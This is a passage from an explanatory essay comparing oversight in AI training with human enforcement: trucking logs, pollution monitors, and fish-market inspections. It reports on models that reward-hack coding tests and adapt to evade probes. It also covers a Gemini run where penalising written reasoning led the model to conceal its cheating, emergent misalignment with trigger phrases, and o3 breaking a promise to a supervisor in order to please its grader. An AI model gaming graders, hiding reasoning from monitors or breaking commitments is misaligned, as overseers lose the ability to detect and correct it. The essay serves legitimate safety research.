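Penalties also prevented cheating more often than screening did when the detector was imperfect. Across all the detectors, cheating exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. One detector was an LLM judge that caught 85–95% of cheats but classified only half of all answers correctly, because it flagged so many honest ones. It still gave some protection when used for penalties, but failed in two of three runs when used for screening.

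Screening can fail badly when the detector discards too many answers. Suppose it removes 14 of the 16 answers to a puzzle, leaving an honest failure worth 0.5 points and a missed cheat worth 3.5. The model can then learn only one thing from that puzzle, which is that cheating is better. The researchers saw this in one or two runs, where cheating took over within a few steps.

Screening harmed coding skill less than penalties did. With equally accurate detectors, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more puzzles than models trained with penalties. When a detector wrongly flags a good answer, screening wastes that answer, while a penalty teaches the model to avoid it. With either method, less accurate detectors produced models that were worse at coding.

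*Countdown-Code* (2026) supports the case for penalties, using a different model that had learned to cheat from examples before reinforcement learning began. It compared several remedies, including inoculation prompting, which tells a model during training that a shortcut is permitted. All reduced cheating to below 20%, but only penalties and removing the bad examples beforehand preserved the model's performance on the real task.

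### How large does the penalty have to be?

One of the three runs that combined penalties with a 90%-accurate detector ended with a lot of cheating because the penalty was too small, even though the detector still worked as designed.

An answer earned 0.5 points for correct formatting and 3 more for passing the tests, so a successful cheat was worth 3.5. The researchers set the penalty at 3, the same as the reward for passing. A caught cheat therefore ended up with 0.5, exactly what an honest failure earned. That sounds sufficient, but the detector missed one cheat in ten, so cheating was worth on average

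0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. For cheating to be worth less, the penalty P has to satisfy 3.5 − 0.9P < 0.5, so it must exceed 3.33. A penalty equal to the gain from cheating is enough only if the detector catches every cheat. Otherwise it must exceed the gain divided by the catch rate. The researchers calculated that a penalty of 4 would have reduced the average value of cheating to −0.1.

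Around step 50 of the run, a few cheats got past the detector and briefly pushed the average reward for cheating above the average for all answers. By around step 100, about 50 of the 256 answers in each step were cheats, and their average reward had settled near the predicted 0.8. From then on, training steadily reinforced cheating over failing.

Even 3.33 is too low if the detector also penalises honest answers. The researchers had simulated 90% accuracy by reversing a random tenth of the correct verdicts, so honest answers were flagged 10% of the time. An honest failure was then worth 0.5 − 0.1P on average, and the penalty had to exceed 3.75. If s is the share of honest attempts that solve the puzzle, q the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the general condition is

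P > 3(1 − s) / (q − f)

| Honest attempts that succeed | Penalty needed with 90% accuracy | Penalty needed with 70% accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 35% | 2.4 | 4.9 |

At 50% accuracy, q equals f and no penalty is large enough, because the detector flags honest answers as often as cheats.

The model solved about 20% of the training puzzles at the start, so with a penalty of 3, cheating and an honest attempt were worth about the same. In a follow-up with the same model, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) estimated that an honest attempt was worth about 1.25 once the model could solve 35% of the puzzles. Cheating was still worth 0.8, so honesty should have been better on average. But this kind of training compares answers to the same puzzle, and on a puzzle the model never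 solves, an honest attempt is worth only 0.2, less than cheating. Wong and colleagues also found less cheating when they included easier puzzles, which fits this calculation.

The calculation is better at predicting whether cheating will spread than whether it will start. With the 70%-accurate detector and a penalty of 3, cheating was worth 1.4 and should easily have become the dominant strategy, yet it stayed below 20% in all three runs. The model hardly ever cheated at first, and it may never have produced enough successful cheats for training to reinforce cheating amid so many random penalties. With only three runs, the result could also be due to chance.

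In *Countdown-Code*, raising the penalty for detected cheating reduced cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of programming tasks and from 14% to 3% on another, neither of which the model had trained on. But that experiment relied on good information about which answers were cheats. If the detector makes mistakes, a larger penalty also punishes wrongly flagged honest work more heavily. Wong and colleagues found that frequent or heavy penalties suppressed cheating but were also more likely to teach the model to evade detection, because the reward came to depend mostly on whether the detector flagged its work.

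### The probe that beat a more accurate detector

One result of the December experiment seems to contradict the earlier prediction that repeatable errors are easier to exploit than random ones. A probe that was about 80% accurate during training held cheating to 0% in all three penalty runs, while the detector with 90% accuracy and random errors allowed an average of 15%. The researchers suggested that the probe might have been responding to signs that the model was about to cheat.

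A simpler explanation is that the probe may well have been better at catching cheats, which is what mattered for deterrence, despite its lower overall accuracy. The runs with the probe contained at most three cheats each, out of about 51,000 answers, so its 80% accuracy is almost entirely a measure of how it treated honest answers and implies a false alarm rate of about 20%. We can infer almost nothing from that figure about its catch rate, which could have been close to 100%. The random detector missed one cheat in ten by design.

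The 15% average also comes from a single bad run out of three. If the two detectors were equally good and one of the six runs failed, there was a 50% chance it would be one of the random detector's three.

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps, and the result reversed. Most runs with an ordinary probe or LLM judge still ended in cheating. Detectors with random errors did as well or better at preventing cheating and preserving coding skill, even when they were no more accurate before training. The models had no pattern to learn in the random errors, but they adapted to the probes and judges, which became less accurate as a result.

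This supports the original prediction, but a repeatable detector can still work if it has few gaps. The ordinary probe in the follow-up was trained on other kinds of data, while the successful probe in December was trained on examples of cheating on similar puzzles. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on examples of cheating from their own coding environment, it also suppressed cheating.

Even the successful probe's scores fell in some runs. Wong and colleagues built it from three runs in which the model had learned to cheat, then tested it in repeats of those runs and in seven runs that used the training data in a different order. Cheating stayed low in both groups. In the seven new runs, however, the probe gave the same text a lower score than it had for the original model, because the model's internal activations had changed. The average drop was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about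 as large as with the ordinary probe that failed. Scores did not drop in the repeated runs.

The models in the new runs were thus both more honest and harder to catch. They seldom cheated, but the probe had become worse at detecting cheating. A developer who saw only the low cheating rate might keep relying on the probe. In the runs where the ordinary probe failed, by contrast, the models first exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start, and their activations shifted only after cheating had become common.

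More capable LLM judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict made one more accurate at the end of training and another less accurate.

An enforcer can choose at random which replies to check, which leaves the model no pattern to exploit. In Cundy and Gleave's main example, training the probe and reviewing its flags takes 54,600 expert checks for 120,000 replies. The same number of random checks would cover 45.5% of replies, more than the one third needed to deter lying. But half of the replies in that example were lies, which is unrealistic. If only a tenth were lies and the company used a cheaper probe, 18,000 checks would be enough to catch 80% of the lies. The same number of random checks would cover 15% of replies, too few to deter lying.

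### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google found out by accident what a penalty can do to this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which explains that it was a small run and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

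| | Change during training |
|---|---:|
| Words associated with cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of cheating in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of cheats that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Cheating probably increased during the run, though anyone judging by the model's reasoning would have thought it had fallen by more than half. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure, there were 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The model still discussed most of its cheating, but it used fewer of the words that a simple search would look for.

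Google compared this with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the process that set the penalty. Words associated with cheating stayed about as frequent throughout that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion of cheating. It is less clear that the penalty caused the rise in cheating, because training alone can increase cheating whenever shortcuts earn a reward.

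Dragan and Popa cite this case of concealment as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a penalty can make a bad model look better while removing a way to discover the problem.

The effect may not be the same size in other companies' models. Cheng points to a benchmark in which Gemini models had more control over the content of their written reasoning than OpenAI's models, and a model with more control could presumably adapt faster. But Wong and colleagues cite 2025 research by Baker and others, which also found that penalising suspicious reasoning can obscure it without stopping the cheating. They cite more recent work suggesting that the same can happen when the detector sees only the final answer, so exempting the reasoning from the penalty may not keep it informative.

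## Does misconduct move to where the detector is not looking?

Misconduct sometimes moves to areas a detector does not cover, but good behaviour can spread there too. When electronic logs made it hard for American truckers to hide long working days, small operators kept to the hours limit more often but committed more unsafe-driving violations. Air near pollution monitors that ran one day in six was slightly cleaner on that day, though the pollution does not seem to have moved to the other five. AI models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other kinds of task. By contrast, footballers accustomed to video review fouled less even in matches without it.

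Misconduct can move to another behaviour, another time or another setting, and an investigator needs different evidence for each. Speeding tickets can show whether truckers speed instead of falsifying their logs, but an investigator needs a second instrument to measure what happens while a monitor is off.

### Truckers kept to their hours but drove less safely

US law limits truckers' hours because tired drivers are dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) explains that a driver may work up to 14 hours a day, driving for up to 11 of them, and must then take 10 hours off. For decades, drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which made violations easy to hide. In December 2017 the government began requiring electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record driving time. The mandate is a fairly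 clean test of how drivers respond to better detection, because it changed the chance of getting caught but not the limit on hours.

Truckers usually earn by the mile, so the devices can reduce their income. A 600-mile trip takes 12 hours at an average of 50 mph. With a paper log, a driver could make the trip and write down 11 hours, the legal limit. To finish it legally, the driver has to average 54.5 mph. A driver who stays at 50 covers only 550 miles and loses about 8% of the day's pay. If slow loading at a warehouse takes up four hours of the 14-hour working day, the driver has to average 60 mph to finish the same trip, even without the compulsory half-hour break.

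Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, examined whether drivers made up for the lost time by driving less safely. According to a University of Arkansas summary, the researchers used four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. Their control group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

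After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes frequently. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen, although the government had expected the mandate to prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

The three researchers gave the unadjusted changes from 2017 to 2018 in EHS Today's *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (2019):

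| Type of carrier | Unsafe-driving violations per week | Crashes per week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent owner-operators | +43.4% | +11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | +18.6% | Similar rise |
| Large carriers | +6.5% | Slight fall, not significant |

These are counts, so they would also rise if small carriers drove more miles. The researchers adjusted for the number of registered carriers and for total freight spending, but industry-wide spending cannot show whether work moved from large carriers to small ones. Better policing is a less likely explanation. Inspectors who spent less time deciphering paper logs might have caught more speeding, but then they would have caught more among large carriers too.

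Deliberate hours violations fell after the mandate but didn't disappear. Inspectors found them in 10.6% of owner-operators' inspections before the mandate, 8.0% in the first months after it and 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018. The researchers suspect that the remaining violators were relying on inspections being rare.

A rise in unsafe driving could explain why crashes did not fall when drivers worked fewer illegal hours. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that up to 20% of truck and bus crashes involve fatigue, though an expert panel found too little evidence for a reliable figure. If the share is 20% and fatigue crashes fell by 43%, as hours violations did, total crashes would fall by 8.6%. A 26% rise in crashes from unsafe driving would cancel that gain if such crashes made up a third of the total. The 8.6% is a generous estimate, because a driver can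 obey the limit and still be tired.

Some critics said the study should have counted only crashes caused by fatigue. Balthrop replied in an interview (Lockridge 2022, *ELD Mandate*) that such crashes are hard to identify and that fatigue is only one factor. A driver whose dashboard shows 20 minutes left has a reason to rush. In the multitask model, each hour the driver gives up makes going faster more valuable.

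The data firm Vigillo reached a different conclusion about speeding. Its chief executive, Steve Bryan, told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry after strict enforcement began. He credited systems that report a truck's speed to the carrier's office. Companies often adopt these systems along with electronic logs. If he is right, drivers sped less because carriers had begun to monitor speed too.

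Bryan did not compare fleets that tracked speed with fleets that didn't, so his explanation is a guess. He also compared the eight months before April 2018 with the eight months after, which puts most of the winter in the first period. The researchers compared similar parts of 2017 and 2018. Both findings could still be true, because industry totals include large fleets whose managers can see how fast their drivers go, while owner-operators have no manager monitoring their speed.

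Trucking may also be unusual. According to the University of Arkansas summary, earlier research on workplace monitoring had found beneficial spillovers, and the trucking study was one of the few to examine a harmful one.

### Cleaner air one day in six

Agents can also behave well only while a detector is on. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate pollution, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Measuring it daily costs about $41,000 a year per site, so many sites measure it every sixth day, which costs about $21,000. The EPA publishes the measurement dates in advance.

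Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate pollution on the other five days, when the monitors were off. The estimates were based on how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013. Neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so a pollution difference that followed one would probably come from the monitoring schedule.

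The satellite detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured other pollutants with no legal limit. Around sites that measured every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant.

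Even a small gap can matter near a legal limit. If the 1.6% gap in the satellite data also applies at ground level, a six-day monitor understates average pollution by about 1.3%. For most of the period, the three-year average for the finest particles had to stay below 15 micrograms per cubic metre. A site that recorded 14.9 would have had a true average of about 15.1.

The gap exceeded 7% when a county's readings for the previous month were above the annual limit, and was close to zero when its air had recently been clean. High readings gave counties more reason to worry, because those that break the limits face stricter rules for factories and can lose federal highway money.

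Local governments probably contributed to this. Factories don't usually have the previous month's readings and would struggle to coordinate, but local agencies have the data and can ask everyone to cut back. The agencies were about 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day. They use these warnings to ask people to drive less and save energy, and earlier research found that the warnings reduced daily traffic in the San Francisco area by 3–3.5%. The monitoring schedule affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so most of the gap must have come from something else.

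Zou also tested whether polluters were moving emissions from monitored days to other days. When a monitor that ran every sixth day closed permanently, pollution rose on the dates when it would have run and hardly changed on other days. If polluters had been postponing emissions, pollution on those other days should have fallen after the closure. The monitors therefore seem to have caused brief cutbacks on monitored days without shifting emissions to other days.

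The distinction matters when judging whether the monitors were worth having. On this evidence, they made the air slightly cleaner one day in six and no dirtier on the others, although the recorded average understated pollution. The trucking mandate, by contrast, may have done real harm on the roads.

Shutting down a monitor is another way to conceal pollution. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for strategic shutdowns among more than 1,300 monitors and identified clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

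### Cheating on code can spread to other tasks

What a model learns under one grader can change its behaviour in places that grader never checks. In one version of this, called emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which trained models to write code with security flaws and not warn the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

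In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks, in a realistic version of the reinforcement learning used for commercial models, also became misaligned in other situations. The misconduct spread from cheating that the graders had rewarded. This differs from the displacement seen in trucking, because no detector had made cheating on code less rewarding.

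MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the models ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like prompts. This mainly fixed behaviour in the kind of situation the training covered. Misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original misbehaviour remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task instead of just answering. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 20 of 100 agentic tests might still do so in 14.

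Inoculation prompting, which permits the shortcut during training, worked better. The model still cheats and earns the reward, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%. Anthropic has begun using it to train its Claude models.

Permission to cheat makes a model better behaved, and MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest this is because models already associate cheating with other bad behaviour, from the text they learned from before this training. When the instructions forbid a hack, or don't mention it, a model with a general tendency to ignore what people want is more likely to find the hack and earn the reward, so training strengthens that tendency. When the instructions permit the hack, an obedient model would use it too, so training is less likely to make the model disobedient.

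### Fixes that depend on the wording of a prompt

Dubiński and colleagues found that several apparent cures for emergent misalignment can leave it in place under particular conditions. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no harmful answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

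They also tried to prevent the damage from insecure code in three ways, then tested the models with ordinary questions and with questions worded to resemble the training data:

| Attempted fix | Harmful answers to ordinary questions | Harmful answers when the prompt resembled training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with ordinary conversations | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations afterwards | Almost none | 0.4% |
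| Saying that the insecure code is for teaching | Almost none | 7.1% |

For the first two fixes, the questions were not about programming, and the only cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text inside a line of code. The results differ too much to count as the same failure. Training on ordinary conversations afterwards nearly worked, leaving about one harmful answer in 240, while mixing the data only hid the problem. Telling the model that the code was for teaching closely resembles inoculation prompting. It worked well for GPT-4o, which gave harmful answers only 0.3% of the time with the teaching cue. The 7.1% figure is for GPT-4.1.

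Inoculation prompting sometimes created a strong trigger. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the formatting of those 90 examples. They then repeated the training with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler when given no instruction, but almost always did when given the training instruction. Some also did when told never to adopt an unexpected character, which suggests they were responding to the instruction's words rather than its meaning.

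This is an extreme example, and the results varied widely. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced Hitler answers 0% of the time in some models and 90% of the time in others. When the researchers trained with a different inoculation prompt, the persona came back only under instructions that closely resembled that prompt.

The experiments also differ from Anthropic's in ways that probably made inoculation look worse. Most of them trained a model to copy answers it had not written, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from its own outputs, the inoculation prompt later triggered harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's outputs. For another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate further, to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues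 did not test full reinforcement learning, so nobody can tell from their results how much conditional misalignment remains in Claude.

A variant that uses an invented word to mark unsafe training material has the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that every prompt containing the word increased misbehaviour. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with ordinary English synonyms often triggered misbehaviour too.

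Conditional misalignment causes much the same problem for developers as the six-day pollution schedule does for regulators. Standard tests measure behaviour only under standard conditions, so the results look clean. But models can behave this way without knowing anything about tests, whereas a county knows when its monitor will run. Training may simply have linked good behaviour to some prompts and bad behaviour to others.

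### When a model follows the grader

Some models seem to take account of how they are graded. The earlier experiment in which o3 favoured the grader over people comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because, under a good grader, a model that aims for a high score will usually do the same thing as one that aims to help.

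The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. They did not state these preferences in a prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

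Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool they needed to finish a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
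| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded. An observer who tested it only with that belief would have concluded that training had made it more honest overall.

The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, o3 increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred over the one it believed users or OpenAI's leaders preferred. Its choices between users and leaders changed much less, so it had not just become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed in the other two.

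The method may be better at measuring change than at showing whom a model ultimately follows. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It generally identified whom each model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. The researchers think that model's training had not fully worked, which is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

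They also tested models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. For one coding-style choice, changing gpt-oss-120b's belief about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. This may explain why cheating spreads. Besides a particular trick, a model may learn to work out what the grader rewards, which is useful in many more situations.

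Højmark and colleagues expect models like this to behave less predictably when nobody is grading them, but they did not test that. The versions of o3 they used also lacked the safety training that a released model receives.

### Why did footballers stay careful?

The footballers' restraint in unmonitored European matches is weaker evidence than the trucking or pollution results. If the restraint is real, it may be because players find it hard to switch between careful and aggressive styles, as Trestcov suggested.

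The difficulty of switching behavior would also help explain why truckers behaved differently, since a driver can speed up in seconds. The pollution data support this explanation, because gaps were especially common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which typically use only about 60% of their capacity and can shift production between days. Coal power plants often run around the clock, so reducing output every sixth day would be expensive. AI models can apparently switch very easily, since one phrase in a prompt can be enough.

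Habit would produce similar behaviour, because a careful player who could change style no longer thinks about doing so. The larger fall in fouls among players with more VAR experience fits either explanation. Pollution control showed no sign of habit, since the gap closed once a monitor retired, even in places that had followed the schedule for years. This makes sense if each cutback required somebody to issue a warning or reduce production, because people would stop once that no longer served a purpose.

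Misconduct is also more likely to move when obeying in one place makes misconduct more attractive in another. A trucker who gives up an hour of driving still has the same load to deliver, so speeding becomes more useful. A footballer who fouls less in the Bundesliga gains nothing extra from fouling in the Champions League, which may partly explain why restraint carried over in football.

The models that learned to cheat differ from the footballers in a more basic way, because the coding graders rewarded cheating, whereas VAR punished fouls. The models' misconduct then spread, as did the footballers' caution. A fairer comparison is with a model that was penalised for cheating. In *Countdown-Code*, larger penalties also reduced cheating on programming tasks outside the training data. This is much like the spread of caution among footballers, although the new tasks were still programming.

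But the same reward can teach different lessons. With inoculation prompting, which tells a model to cheat during training, the model receives the same reward for the same cheat but misbehaves much less elsewhere. What spreads seems to depend on what the rewarded behaviour has in common with other situations, including whether the model was defying an instruction or following one. Similarly, some footballers may have learned from VAR that fouling is risky, while others may have learned only that fouling on camera is risky.

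Evidence from a league that dropped VAR after several years could help distinguish these explanations. If fouls returned in the first few matches, players had probably been calculating all along and had not thought it worth adjusting for a single European match. A slow return over a season would suggest habit or difficulty relearning an old style. Trestcov's data cover only the first season with VAR, when no player had more than a year's experience of it.

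## How can an enforcer make compliance the easier thing to learn?

An enforcer can leave agents fewer safe ways to break the rule, or make breaking it less rewarding. In a field experiment in Chile, unpredictable inspections of fish markets cut illegal sales by 19 percentage points, while predictable ones cut them by 6. A campaign that told shoppers about the ban worked about as well as inspections did on average, and vendors did not respond by hiding their fish. The evidence from AI training is harder to interpret, partly because developers sometimes measure cheating with the same detector they use to punish it.

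### Unpredictable inspections

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes an experiment run with the national fisheries agency during the 2015 ban. It covered 106 groups of vendors that each move between street markets on different days of the week. The agency inspected 83 of the groups, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on days the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

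To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent mystery shoppers, who posed as customers and asked for hake. They compared inspected and uninspected markets:

| Inspections | Change in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unpredictable | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Predictable | −6.0 | $13.11 |
| Once a week | −16.2 | $4.13 |
| Twice a week | −7.0 | $17.79 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between unpredictable and predictable inspections (p = 0.036). Unpredictable inspections cost about 10% more, because inspectors had to be on call for longer, but saved roughly three times as many fish as predictable ones. The researchers also suggest that frequent visits backfired by teaching vendors how to evade inspectors. That is much less certain because chance could easily explain the difference between one visit a week and two (p = 0.28).

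Predictable inspections seem to have displaced some hake sales. Vendors sold more in markets where, and on weekdays when, they had not met an inspector, much as the air near American pollution monitors was dirtier on unmonitored days. The agency chose which of a group's markets to inspect, so this comparison of hake sales is less reliable than the main one.

Random inspections deter violations only if there are enough of them. Under the earlier payoffs, violations are worthwhile unless the enforcer catches at least a third of them. Suppose a visit always catches a seller who is breaking the rules. If inspectors can visit one of two markets each day and choose by tossing a coin, they catch half the violations in each, which is enough to deter sellers. If they always visit the same market, sellers can safely break the rules in the other. But if inspectors can make only two visits every five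 days, splitting them evenly would catch 20% of violations in each market and deter nobody. Making both visits to one market would catch 40% there, enough to deter sellers in that market. The model in *Slippery Fish* has the same exception.

Unpredictable visits also don't stop vendors from exploiting what inspectors overlook. Some vendors hid hake in coolers behind the stall, and others put it on ice and said it had been frozen since August, before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected groups used one of these tricks. The shoppers saw neither trick in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from an inspected one.

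### Randomness in the rule itself

An enforcer can also randomise the decision. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows how this can help when a score has a maximum, so that the enforcer can't raise the threshold.

Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and score 2, the maximum. The rest score 1 but can fake a 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and faking subtracts 0.5. If the evaluator accepts only 2s, every unqualified applicant fakes one, and half the decisions are wrong whether the evaluator then accepts or rejects everybody. If the evaluator instead accepts all the 2s and a random half of the 1s, faking raises an unqualified applicant's chance of acceptance from 50% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.5, the same amount that faking subtracts, so nobody has a reason to fake. The evaluator accepts all the qualified applicants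 and half of the others, and 75% of the decisions are right.

This works only if the evaluator keeps the promise. Once all the scores are genuine, rejecting every applicant who scores 1 would give perfect accuracy, but applicants who expected that would go back to faking. Braverman and Garg prove that, in their model, the evaluator faces this temptation whenever a random rule is more accurate than the best fixed one. They suggest using a noisier measurement instead, for example by limiting what the evaluator may see, because withholding information from an institution is easier than making it ignore what it knows.

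*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies an evaluator who publishes several rules and draws one at random for each applicant. If two rules are equally likely and an applicant can fake compliance with only one, the applicant will fail half the time. The best mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because a mixture can put all its weight on one rule. In tests on three datasets, mixtures of two rules beat the best single rule when faking took moderate effort. Presumably, applicants can satisfy both rules when faking is very easy, and faking is not worth the effort under either rule when it is very hard.

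They also compared randomness with secrecy. Hiding a single rule sometimes worked better than randomizing if applicants acted alone, but it lost its advantage once they shared a few observations. Athletes and coaches share what works, so a secret threshold in a taekwondo vest would probably not stay useful for long. Sharing does not help against a random draw, because agents already know the odds and nobody knows the next result.

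One objection to random decision rules is that two applicants with identical records can get different decisions, which Braverman and Garg note the law may forbid. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) similarly criticises using randomness to equalise error rates between groups, because the people affected are picked by luck and are not necessarily the uncertain cases. But a fixed cut-off also treats similar people differently, since it accepts one person and rejects another who scored slightly lower. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that in some cases only a random rule can give similar people similar chances, though this may not satisfy a rejected applicant, who cares about the result.

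Random inspection is easier to defend than random acceptance because everybody faces the same rule, and an honest person who is inspected loses little as long as false alarms are rare.

### Testing the detector on altered work

One way to test a grader is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the score changes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, do this with answers graded by a language model. For each answer, they generate five versions with the same content in a different format, for example with bullet points turned into paragraphs. They generate another five that keep the format but paraphrase the content or reduce it to key information. If F is the average drop in score when the format changes and C is the average drop when the content changes, the test flags an answer when

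F / (F + C) > 0.6

(The full formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, a ratio of 0.35, so it passed. A repetitive summary full of bullet points scored 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but 5.1 from people. It had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, a ratio of about 1.6. The paper says the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, which is false when changing the content raises the score, but the result here is still clear. A more serious problem is that a good paraphrase of a good answer should also score well, so a small C is not in itself a sign of gaming.

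The researchers combined this test with two other detectors and tried them on 1,200 answers that people had labelled. They report that the detectors caught 78.6% of the answers that gamed the judge, and that 74.2% of flags were correct. But those are the figures for the best of their eight combinations of task and judge, so they can't be right for all eight together. Elsewhere the paper gives 75.2% and 71.7%, which fit the individual results better. About 17% of the answers gamed the judge, so at these lower rates, the detectors would catch about 129 of 171 gamed answers in every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 51 honest ones, a false alarm rate of 6%.

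A version for simpler systems, such as agents that play video games, slightly changes the simulated physics or other features an agent might exploit. An agent that relies on a bug should then lose its high score. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, this version caught 81.7% of reward hacking, and 78.4% of its flags were correct.

The format test caught only 11–18% of confident falsehoods, flattery and invented citations, because these do not depend on format. A second detector, which tracks how well the judge's scores agree with people's, caught 67–71% of them. The share of correct flags fell to 65.9% when the model being tested had information about how the detectors worked, but further defences brought it back up to 78.1%.

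Training an agent against the detector is another useful test, because it can reveal exploits that nobody thought to include. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tested its grader on correct answers altered in ways known to preserve or spoil them. It also trained an agent against an early version of the grader. The agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code, which led the LLM judge inside the grader to accept wrong ones. Adding a style check stopped this.

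### Revising the detector during training

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen AI team, argues that no fixed check keeps working as a model improves. A good check has to work at scale, reflect what users want and be hard to exploit, but each common method fails one of these requirements. Tests cover little of what users want, models learn to exploit LLM judges, and expert reviewers cannot grade millions of outputs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, also concludes that any single learned check is open to attack.

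The team trained models to build web pages, and the models learned to exploit judges that looked at code and screenshots. These judges gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote more and more of it. The team then based the scores on what happened when software clicked through each page in a browser. Code length stayed stable, and the models did better on new tasks.

For bug fixing, the team added a monitor that reads a log of everything the agent did and penalises suspicious steps, such as looking up the original fix online. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines new runs, and any exploit that keeps recurring goes onto the monitor's list. Averages over three benchmarks changed as follows:

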